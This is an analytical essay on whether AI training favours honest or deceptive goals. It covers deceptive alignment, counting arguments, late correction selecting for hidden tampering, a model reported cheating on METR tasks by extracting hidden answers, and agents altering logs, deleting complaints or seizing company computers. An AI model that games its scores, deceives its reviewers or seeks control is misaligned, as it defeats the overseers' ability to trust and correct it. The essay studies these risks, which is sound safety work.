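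A preference for simplicity may even select the wrong answer. Since the planner p and the reward R together are enough to compute the policy π, no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. A planner that always produces π, paired with a reward that values everything at zero, is barely longer than π, so it is among the simplest pairs. A true account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd pairs like the zero-reward one are short, but they argue only informally that true accounts are long. They also sketch a proof that taking running time into account doesn't solve the problem.

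To fix this, they propose adding assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

### How far the theorem applies to AI training

A company with a flawless record of an agent's repairs is in a similar position. It knows what the agent did but not why, and it can't assume that the simplest explanation is the honest one. However, the harmful planner is as competent as the honest one, so it is not a perverse planner.

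One of Armstrong and Mindermann's own examples is closer to this case. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and call because, given the odds, Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he will. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call.

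Reading the algorithm in Alice's head might settle the question, because it estimates her chances from the cards in one case and from Bob's manner in the other. An observer could also let her see Bob's cards. If she knew that his hand was weaker, she would call if she wanted to win the money but fold if she wanted to let him win.

AI trainers can try both methods, running the same agent in thousands of altered situations and examining the network's weights. The analogy with the theorem fails because the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same action in every situation, whereas an honest and a harmful planner must act differently somewhere, or the harmful one would never do any harm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that trainers can't detect a harmful planner. Trainers also have an easier problem than the machine that watches Alice, because they only need to predict what the agent will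 do, not identify its true goal. An agent that behaved well in every situation it ever met would be safe to use whichever pair described it.

Neither method is certain to work. A harmful planner that recognises an altered situation as a test may behave as the honest planner would, and the two would then tie again. Reading Alice's algorithm helps only if the part labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, but the weights of a neural network have no labels.

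### What follows for optimists and pessimists

Suppose a developer trains the payment agent for much longer, and h rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The expected reward then rises from 0.56 to 0.77, but this improvement is not evidence that q has changed. The indifference claim therefore removes one reason to expect training to cause harm and one reason to expect it to remove harm.

Christiano argued in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay that training on a short-term score could push a system both towards the precise short-term goal of scoring well and towards arbitrary long-term goals that give it a reason to score well. He said that which of these would result was "a messy empirical question", and he doubted that any check on behaviour could easily push training back towards the short-term goal. One of the essayists replied that people's predictions about inductive bias are more likely than not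 to be far wrong unless they have close analogies in present systems or good theoretical models. This caution is reasonable, but it applies to confident predictions of safety as much as to confident predictions of danger.

Some pessimistic arguments rely on the same gap between behaviour and aims. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes language models' training data as "genuinely ambiguous" between the aim developers intend and similar ones. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* rests partly on the premise that training on behaviour can't precisely specify a system's final goals, and concludes that the system's goals are unlikely to match people's. The indifference claim supports the premise but not the conclusion. If the scores are consistent with several goals, a harmful one is likely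 only if harmful goals were collectively likely to begin with or something other than reward favoured them.

*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* argues, roughly, that several types of model could aim explicitly at the training objective and score perfectly, and that some of them would be deceptive. It first considers how likely a model picked at random from these is to be deceptive, and then what difference it makes to train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard method of adjusting a network's weights. An optimist has to answer the same questions. Even if training does not favour harmful planners, the optimist can conclude that the trained system is probably safe only if harmful planners were improbable to begin with.

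Even if q stays constant, further training can increase the danger, because it makes whichever planner is present more capable. Suppose, again only for illustration, that q is 1 per cent and that a harmful planner with few heuristics would have a 1 per cent chance of taking lasting control of the company's computers. The overall chance is then 1 in 10,000. If training raises the harmful planner's chance of success to 20 per cent, the overall chance rises to 1 in 500, even though q has not changed. So if the transfer claim is true, the indifference claim is less reassuring than it might seem.

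### Wentworth and Turner on feedback

In 2022 Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, collected arguments for and against the view that AI capabilities will generalise further than alignment. In the comments, Wentworth and another alignment researcher, Alex Turner, disagreed about whether feedback alone could ever give a system the right aims.

Wentworth argued that aligning a powerful system requires something fundamentally different from feedback. The familiar plan is to train a system on an imperfect signal, such as human approval, watch for the ways it goes wrong, and improve it. He objected that the real feedback signal is then whatever the developers use to notice problems, and that this signal is imperfect too, because people often can't tell that something has gone wrong even in hindsight.

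Suppose the company runs automatic tests on the payment agent's code, has a senior engineer review it, and checks for customer complaints a month later. If any of these revealed a problem, the company would change the training. The honest and harmful planners both pass every stage, so adding more stages of the same kind would still not make reward favour either one.

The payment example is in one respect harder than the problem Wentworth described. In his problem, feedback fails because people misjudge the results, whereas here the engineer and the customers judge every repair correctly and still learn nothing about the agent's aim. Another commenter was more hopeful about feedback, because people can reliably say that they don't want to be killed and AI systems could help them understand a proposed plan. Wentworth replied that this would work only if, in almost every case, protecting people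 from being fooled were easier than fooling them. But in the payment example, the agent doesn't need to fool anyone about the repair, because the engineer could understand it completely and still not know what the agent intends to do next year.

Turner objected to the idea that feedback has to describe a goal that would be safe to pursue without limit. He sees reward as something that changes how a system thinks. In his example, an AI system says that it hates dogs and later denies saying so. When its trainers catch and penalise the lie, training weakens the patterns of thought that produced it and may strengthen others. The system might learn to be honest where a human would lie, or it might learn something quite alien. Either way, it need not come to want reward. Turner argued that people learn from rewards throughout their lives but mostly don't devote themselves to maximising reward.

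He had set out this view more fully in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The honest payment agent would fix the program even if nobody scored it, so it is not a reward optimizer, although reward has shaped it. Ordinary training might never make it choose between getting reward and completing the task.

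Turner later specified that the essay concerns methods that adjust a system directly from its scored attempts, without a learned model of the effects of its actions. The payment agent is trained this way. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. PlaNet, the planning agent described earlier, seems to be an example, since it chooses actions by predicting how much reward they will bring.

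Turner's account explains how the company could end up with an honest agent even though its tests don't measure honesty. When the agent fixes the program, the reward strengthens its heuristics along with whichever motive led it to do so, whether it wanted to do the assigned job or wanted a good score to bring it closer to running the company's computers. The penalty for lying about dogs helps because the trainers catch the lie. If the harmful planner gave a false reason for wanting the transaction records and nobody found out, no penalty would weaken the pattern of thought behind the lie.

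Turner himself made a similar point elsewhere in the discussion. Someone had proposed a reward function for noughts and crosses, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, as an example of reward that captures what a person wants. Turner replied that a deceptive agent could play perfectly throughout training and then kill everyone in deployment. He didn't consider this a real danger in noughts and crosses, but used it to argue that a reward function doesn't describe a goal, so it makes little sense to ask whether it captures the right one.

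After talking with Wentworth in person, Turner accepted a narrower claim than the one he had first thought Wentworth was making. He agreed that developers can't solve alignment by checking whether a system does good things without examining how it thinks, or by adjusting successive generations of systems according to how well they seem to behave. Developers need some theory to interpret the evidence. The payment example supports this narrower claim. But if feedback can include what researchers find inside the network, or a test that the harmful planner fails to recognise, the example doesn't support Wentworth's conclusion that feedback must be inadequate.

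If reward strengthens whichever motives already produce good work, the result depends heavily on which motives the model had before reinforcement learning. Turner has since said that he gave this too little weight in 2022. Language models are pretrained on text about reward, so they may already have thoughts of seeking it that reinforcement learning could strengthen, and he now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did then. Similarly, a model pretrained on text about conscientious engineers and about machines that seize power could start reinforcement learning with some tendency to think like either.

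## The case that skill at short tasks does not make a long-range strategist

A system that left training with a harmful long-run goal would still need the skill to reach it. Short tasks give it little practice at politics or business rivalry, and more practice might not help much. In their 2022 essay, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a planner has to look, so exceptional skill at short tasks would not become a decisive advantage in long-range strategy.

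### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term work depends on how soon anyone can judge the result. A bridge has to last for decades, but designing one is short-term work because engineers can test the design's stability before construction. Choosing shares to maximise next week's return is also short-term, whereas finding a strategy to maximise a company's value over ten years is long-term.

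A reader of the essay objected that this does not divide the professions as neatly as it seems to. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, but it was far from clear that his outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many companies, meanwhile, plan only as far as the next quarter.

Barak and Edelman grant that somebody may build a powerful AI system with long-term goals. But they argue that people would lose control only if such systems also dominated every other kind of AI in several key fields, because people will have AI with short-term goals to help them. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive could understand the reason and check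 the result. An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it found strategies that nobody could explain, like a chess move that can be justified only by working through an enormous tree of possible replies. The board would have to follow it blindly for years, and they doubt that any sensible board would.

One commenter thought that almost everyone might choose long-term systems even if they were only slightly more capable, with an advantage about equal to that from 50 per cent more computing power. Barak and Edelman also hoped that developers could extract short-term modules from a long-term system and use those instead. Christiano, who wrote the most detailed reply to the essay, knew of no compelling example of this, and Edelman agreed that it would probably be extremely hard.

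### Where forecasts stop improving

The argument about long-range skill starts with weather forecasting. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its present state grow large over time. Elaborate computer models beat simple rules by a wide margin for some days ahead, but their lead then shrinks until no method does better than a simple baseline such as the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same of economies and other large human systems, where the outcome depends on many people who are themselves hard to predict. They cite forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to work only on questions that a rule of thumb can't answer but a better method can.

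Another commenter proposed a correction, arguing that even in a very chaotic system, a cleverer forecaster can usually find some structure that others have missed. The best possible forecast therefore requires more and more skill as the range grows, but the benefit of that skill shrinks. Two forecasters of unequal ability will both do well on tomorrow's weather and both do badly on next year's, and the gap between them will be widest somewhere in the middle. On this view, the essay's conclusion holds in a weaker form, since a superior planner would still have a small advantage at long range.

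Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected to the use of chaos theory. The standard result, that forecasts eventually lose all information about the starting point, applies to systems confined to a limited range of states. Wealth and technology are not confined on the timescales that matter here. They have kept growing, and humanity is still far from the physical limits, so one planner has ample room to get ahead of another.

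Barak answered that simple rules usually capture the predictable part of such growth as well as complicated ones do, and that the rest is noise, which affects complicated rules more. Kosoy replied that fast and slow processes run at the same time, and that the state a fast process settles into helps steer the slower ones. A planner can therefore decide what it wants from the slow processes and work back to what it should do now.

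Barak's answer is reasonable about forecasting but less reassuring about harmful planners. "Acquire money, computers and information" is itself a simple rule that works without a ten-year forecast. If chaos makes every elaborate strategy fail, a harmful planner would fall back on simple instrumental subgoals, as its opponents would, and the outcome would depend on who pursued them more effectively. A third commenter similarly argued that a system with no advantage in long plans would choose short ones, such as breaking into computer networks and copying itself onto as many machines as it could.

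### The test scores of Swedish executives

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, which Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to the men's later occupations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors and 1.0 for economists. Yet the executives earned 1.9 million kronor a year and the doctors 640,000. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of the population, about three standard deviations above the average.

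Christiano thought this was the weakest part of the essay. He pointed out that large-company executives are still well above average, that test scores capture only some kinds of mental ability, that experience matters a great deal, and that companies do not always pick the best candidate. He also took executives' high pay and their success in moving between companies as some evidence that their ability matters.

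The Swedish figures also show a pattern that supports his view more than the essay's. Executives of the smallest companies in the data, with 10 to 24 employees, scored 0.4 standard deviations above the average, those of medium-sized companies 0.6 and those of the largest 0.85. Another commenter cited *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, a study of the same data, which found that executives' scores rose, though not steeply, with their companies' assets and their own pay.

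Edelman conceded that the executive data might be the essay's weakest point, and said the lack of good evidence about intelligence and long-term planning was a major source of his uncertainty. His fallback argument was that even if cleverer executives did better, short-term AI might supply whatever an ordinary executive lacked. That may be true, but the Swedish scores cannot support it, because they compare people with one another and provide very little evidence about a system that reads and calculates much faster than any person.

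### Short-range skill turned against oversight

A system might be able to do serious harm without being a good strategist. Christiano agreed with Barak and Edelman that AI systems would probably be best at short, well-defined decisions, and he thought that deliberately limiting them to such work could delay the danger considerably. But he objected that short-range skill is enough to defeat the people checking the work.

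Suppose the company in the payment example scores its agent an hour after a repair, based on how much computing power the program has used, what the logs record and what customers have reported. Even if the agent understands the business no better than an average employee, it could raise its score by altering the logs, deleting complaints or misleading customers, all of which take minutes. Christiano also described two ways such training might produce long-run goals, but this objection does not depend on them.

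Barak replied that managers would give each system a concrete and measurable target. A manager who cannot read code can still hold an engineer to the claim that new code will make a website faster, and separate systems could write the code and test it. Christiano liked the idea but was unsure how widely it would apply. He compared it to people with no technical training settling a dispute between senior software engineers who care only about looking good that day. He suspected that large organisations get good results from experts mainly because they build trust in those experts over years.

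The same difficulty affects the contest between people with short-term AI and a hostile long-term system. Barak and Edelman hoped that short-term AI would help people build formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to behave as specified. Kosoy pointed out that such a proof covers only what people include in it, so it may assume perfect hardware when an attacker has found a flaw in the chips. Barak thought that attackers and defenders would both gain from AI, as they do from other tools, and that the balance would not necessarily shift. Christiano saw a more serious problem, which was that the defenders would be AI systems too and might join the other side if their aims were also wrong.

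Despite this disagreement, Barak and Christiano largely agree about what long-range planning consists of. Barak predicted that a car able to drive itself from New York to Los Angeles would break the trip into many small ones, and that nobody would train it by rewarding it only on arrival in California. Christiano likewise thought that most planning is short-range thinking applied to long-range questions, though he allowed that forming new concepts or understanding a subject deeply might take longer practice. Barak found the small steps reassuring because people can check each one. But if long plans are made of short steps, the transfer claim follows, because a system that learned only the short steps has already learned most of what a long plan requires.

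### How long the tasks have become

Since 2022, researchers have measured the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

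Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values, read from METR's data file on 6 October 2026. Times are in hours, and the ratio is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon. The last two columns show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Interval for 50% | Interval for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 6 | 2.7–10.4 | 0.4–1.8 |
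| GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 5 | 3.3–13.6 | 0.5–2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 10 | 5.3–60.6 | 0.5–2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.9–11.6 | 0.9–2.7 |
| GPT-5.4, Mar 2026 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 6 | 3.1–12.8 | 0.4–1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), Apr 2026 | 17.4 | 3.1 | 6 | 8.5–55.1 | 1.6–6.7 |

At the start of 2024, the best models could complete tasks of about four minutes. METR currently estimates that the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, doubles about every 129 days.

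The highest value needs particular caution. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and Metavert explains that this is because only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. METR (2026) also detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon would be about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

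### A long task can have a short aim

None of these figures measures how far into the future a system's goals extend. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the number of hours it takes people. METR points out that this is not the length of time an agent can work alone, because agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Stringing easy tasks together does not lengthen the horizon either. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

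An agent with a one-hour horizon might still have a goal ten years away, just as someone might work a one-hour shift to save for a house. METR (2026) evaluated the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks and said its summary did not attempt to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

The figures also don't measure what Barak and Edelman meant by long-term work. Every task in METR's time-horizon suite has clear success criteria that a computer can check, so by the essay's definition all of them are short-term, even those that would take a person two days. Growth from four minutes to 16 hours shows that AI systems can do much longer checkable tasks, but it doesn't test the claim about strategy over years.

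Barak and Edelman used GPT-3 to argue that a system trained on short tasks need not develop long-range aims. GPT-3 learned to predict one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. If it wrote "blah" over and over, the first few would be poor predictions, but after about ten the next "blah" would be almost certain. A system trained to maximize its total score over a long passage might accept the early losses for the later gains. GPT-3 doesn't, because its training scored each prediction separately. They expected that a programming agent trained on separate tasks would likewise not write a faulty test today to make tomorrow's task easier.

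The example shows that training on separate scores need not teach a system to trade one score for another. It does not rule out a goal unrelated to total score. In a footnote to the essay, Barak and Edelman admit that training in short episodes could accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, though they thought this would be easier to avoid than the problem of giving a long-term system the right goals.

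### Small errors over many steps

A simple calculation suggests why improvement at short tasks might lengthen the tasks a system can finish. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole. Its chance of finishing is pⁿ. It has even odds when

pⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

Raising reliability per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises n from about 69 to about 693. On a test of single steps, this gain of less than one percentage point could look like stalled progress, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

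Real agents can also recover from mistakes. If an agent slips on one step in a hundred but notices and repairs nine slips out of ten, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the limit again rises from 69 steps to 693. The heuristics from the payment repair help agents recover in this way, such as saving a copy before a change and looking for whatever is blocking progress.

Barak and Edelman used the same arithmetic to argue that long tasks are hard to train on. If each step carries a 1 per cent risk of a dead end, an agent will finish a thousand-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, so it will learn almost nothing from a reward that comes only at the end. But the calculation also shows how developers can get around this, by training on fifty-step tasks, where success is common. If that raises reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent on steps of the same kind, the agent will complete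 the thousand-step task more than a third of the time without having practised it.

Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of compounding in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To measure execution alone, they gave language models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list that pairs words with numbers. On each turn it gets one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

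But the models made more mistakes per step as the task went on, and only partly because they had more text to keep track of. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models became more likely to err on the next one. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason in writing before they answered did. The simple formula therefore overestimates how well models that answer without reasoning first will do on long tasks.

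METR's results depart from the formula too. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8). In the table it is 4 to 10 times as long. A likely explanation is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for a model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Greater reliability per step would help on the tasks with mixed results, but a model that always fails a task probably lacks a particular skill the task requires.

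Compounding is also largely separate from the unpredictability that Barak and Edelman emphasised. An agent may carry out all 693 steps correctly and still lose because a rival did something nobody could have foreseen.

### Which parts of the 2022 case survive

The essay's prediction that AI would be better at checkable work than at judgement has held up well so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest results. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

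Internal OpenAI figures also support this view. The Russian technology site iXBT reported them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts at monitoring model training, but in only 29 per cent of attempts at building environments in which to train and test models. OpenAI researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model.

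The essay's explanation is less certain. Designing a test and weighing a philosophical argument do not require forecasting a chaotic world. A more likely reason for the lag is that reinforcement learning requires a score, and good judgement is hard to score. If so, the lag should shrink as developers find ways to score judgement, whereas a lag caused by chaos would remain however they trained the system.

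Barak and Edelman's view of reinforcement learning has held up less well. They wrote that it had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but it has since driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics. The length of checkable tasks that models can complete has grown enormously, although the benchmark may overstate their ability. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. These rates are much lower than one would expect from METR's curves for the leading models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which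 tasks they give to agents, so the trend inside the company is also hard to interpret.

Barak and Edelman's doubts about elaborate ten-year schemes remain plausible, though nobody has tested them properly. These doubts are a reason to think a harmful planner would not be an unbeatable strategist. They are much less reassuring about a planner that relied on simple subgoals and on deceiving its reviewers, because tampering with an hour's logs is short-term work by the essay's own definition, and Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel at such work.

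## What could tilt training towards one planner or the other

When an honest planner and a harmful one earn the same reward, something other than reward determines which of them the network becomes. But exact ties are unlikely, and even a difference of one point in a hundred, too small to notice in a single episode, adds up over thousands of rounds of training.

### Correcting the damage too late

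Developers' attempts to fix bad behaviour might favour long-run aims. Christiano (2022), in *Mechanism 1*, starts with the company that scores its agent by the first hour's results, which gives the agent a reason to tamper with logs and complaints. The company could instead read the code and ask the agent to explain it. But he thought competition would often push companies towards scoring results, because running an engineer's code is a very useful way to judge it, especially when the engineer is better than the reviewer.

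Suppose the company finds out about the tampering a month later, perhaps by phoning customers. It trains the agent on those episodes as examples of what not to do, and the tampering soon stops. The agent may have learned not to tamper, or only not to tamper in ways the company would discover within a month. The second lesson would require it to look a month ahead, although the company only wanted an hour's work from it.

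Christiano compares this to *overfitting*, in which a network learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the general pattern. The company wanted an agent that did nothing bad, but it trained one that was never caught doing anything bad. If the company keeps training away every failure it can find and reverse, the only failures left will be those it can't find or can't reverse.

The same thing can happen even if the company never trains on the bad episodes. Suppose that 5 per cent of systems have long-run goals and 95 per cent have short-run goals. The short-run systems tamper whenever it pays, while the long-run systems hold back because they foresee the later check. If the company discards a fraction r of the short-run systems and none of the others, the long-run share of what remains is

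5 ÷ (5 + 95(1 − r))

Long-run systems make up about 34 per cent of the remaining systems if the company discards 90 per cent of the short-run ones, and about 84 per cent if it discards 99 per cent. A more thorough check therefore leaves a higher proportion of long-run systems, although it creates no new ones.

These figures leave out honest planners, which would also pass the check. Suppose that out of a hundred systems 5 are harmful planners, 10 are honest planners and 85 are short-sighted cheats. If the check removes 99 per cent of the cheats, about 32 per cent of the remaining systems are harmful planners and about 63 per cent are honest ones. Late correction therefore favours long-run aims over short-sighted cheating, but it does not by itself favour harmful planners over honest ones, which still outnumber them two to one. Honest planners are in greater danger earlier in training. If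 tampering raised the hourly score, training might have removed most of them before anybody phoned a customer, while a harmful planner could go on tampering wherever it expected never to be caught.

Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore the problem Christiano was describing. He thought covering up tampering almost every time sounded very difficult, even for a system more capable than people, so some of the damage would come to light and alarm everyone. He compared using a misaligned AI system to employing a dishonest person or keeping poor accounts, which companies take costly steps to avoid because they bear the risk themselves. Another commenter expected most of the harm to fall on society. If a penalty makes an agent stop committing accounting fraud, the company has little reason to ask why it stopped. The commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics.

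Christiano agreed that risky tampering would almost certainly hurt profits, and he didn't expect AI systems to be very good at hiding it until training made them good at it. But he thought developers could quickly train away any problem common enough to hurt profits, without having solved it. Unless there was a fairly easy technical solution, companies willing to do this would put pressure on the rest. His wild guess was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

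The first failures would probably cause alarm, as Edelman says, but alarmed companies look for a quick fix, and the quickest is the one Christiano warned about. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a mild form of this problem in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Developers who keep finding bad behaviour in their tests may end up training on something close to the tests, which can teach a model to recognise when it is being tested. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

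### Counting the goals that lead to good scores

The other route to long-run goals that Christiano described is deceptive alignment. Like Carlsmith, he argued that many long-run goals would lead an agent to score well but very few short-run goals would, because a short-run goal has to match the score closely. He estimated about a 25 per cent chance that deceptive alignment would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

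Edelman pointed out that deceptive alignment would have to happen extremely consistently to leave people without any trustworthy short-term AI. Christiano agreed that the situation would be much better if it happened only sometimes. But people might be unable to tell the deceptive systems from those that only sought reward, and might find the reward-seeking systems unusable because they kept tampering with their scores. If developers then kept whatever seemed to work, they would select for deception, so the two routes could reinforce each other.

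The claim about numbers is a *counting argument*. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys to draw from, then without a strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. Carlsmith illustrates it with a system rewarded during training for collecting gold coins within an episode. A system that does well without scheming must want the coins, something that very closely accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time and still collect the coins as a means to that goal.

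Carlsmith doubts the strict version of this argument, which treats training as a random draw in which every high-scoring system is equally likely. Suppose Bob lives near ten times as many Chinese restaurants as Mexican ones. If he prefers Mexican food, those numbers are a poor guide to where he had dinner. Similarly, training may be more likely to produce one class of system than another, regardless of how many systems each class contains.

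Training can also overcome a very large difference in the number of possible goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemer-like goals for each non-schemer-like goal that fits. If each training step can halve the number of goals still in contention, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel that advantage. Training a very large model might take more than a million steps.

He finds a looser version of the argument more persuasive, though he admits it is unprincipled. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good reason to think training will avoid it.

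Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and almost every function that fits the 992 examples gets most of the others wrong. If counting were a reliable guide, the network would have memorised its examples and failed on new sums.

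Ordinary training can avoid bad solutions that networks are capable of learning. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that classify their training examples almost perfectly but do little better than chance on new ones. The weights of these networks are close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training reached a solution that was right on 98.5 per cent of new examples.

Belrose and Pope argue that the expectation of scheming rests on a faulty rule, the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome equal probability unless there is a reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50 per cent chance. Without this principle, they see very little reason to expect scheming, and they suggest a probability of 0.1 per cent or less that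 it would emerge spontaneously.

Several commenters replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the network's weights instead of functions. Training adjusts weights, and many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, which was also Wentworth's reason for expecting training to find general search. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalise. But a critic of this reply asked why the counting would still matter once some goals are much more probable than others. A biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 probably has a bias near 0.6, even though almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong.

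The comparison with addition also fails because a harmful planner would succeed on ordinary new tasks, since good work serves its goal. A network that has memorised 992 sums will fail on ordinary new sums, so anyone can expose it with a fresh set of problems. The addition experiment shows that training favours general solutions, but both planners are general solutions, so it doesn't show which one training would favour.

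Belrose and Pope also deny that a trained system must contain a definite goal. On their view, it learns habits triggered by particular situations, and what people call its goal is a neat summary of its behaviour. Their example is a frog that snaps at flies. Evolution only had to produce a frog that behaved well in the situations it was likely to meet, which didn't require settling whether the frog aims at flies or at little black dots.

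They add that even a system with an explicit internal measure won't necessarily pursue it cleverly. A hospital's planning system might generate thousands of operation plans and choose the one that a learned classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that a harder search would find plans that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating. They don't expect the system to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery.

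This is a good objection to assuming that every inner measure is a long-run goal. It is less effective against the harmful planner, which by definition works out how to reach a distant outcome. Such a planner may be rare, but if one exists, it will behave differently from the honest planner when it gets a real chance to take control, and training may never have included that situation. Belrose and Pope have shown that merely counting goals is weak evidence of danger, but refuting that argument for scheming isn't enough to support their figure of 0.1 per cent.

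### Whether harmful goals are simpler

A related argument is that training favours simple solutions and that a harmful planner can have a simpler goal than an honest one. Almost any long-run goal would lead a harmful planner to score well, so training could select the simplest of them. An honest planner's goal has to include the assigned task and perhaps honesty, and these may be complicated ideas.

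Carlsmith tried to estimate how many weights a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion weights devotes 1 per cent of them to 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes up a million weights, or a millionth of the model. But a harmful planner also needs the concept of honesty in order to imitate honest behaviour. A simpler goal could therefore save only weights that connect the concept to the system's aims. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 binary digits can label any one of them. At one weight per digit, a simpler goal might save at most 50 weights, about one twenty-billionth of the model.

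The estimate is crude, but it suggests that simplicity gives the harmful planner very little advantage. Carlsmith also notes that a strong preference for simple goals would lead to strange predictions. If maximising hydrogen were the simplest long-run goal, training on gold coins might produce a system that wanted hydrogen, even though hydrogen had never mattered in training. Concepts that matter in training may be easier to turn into goals, but then the assigned task and the reward would have the same advantage.

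Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle cue that it could escape. That may make scheming harder to learn. But an honest coding agent also has to change course because of a single digit in an error log, so this bias doesn't clearly favour either planner.

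### The reward that an honest system gives up

Some researchers think training would break the tie against a truly aligned system, because that system would pass up some reward. If it cared about people as its trainers hoped, it might spend part of its training wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems was the best use of its time. It might also tell a rater something unwelcome. A system with a stranger aim that suited the work better would not have these doubts and would score slightly higher.

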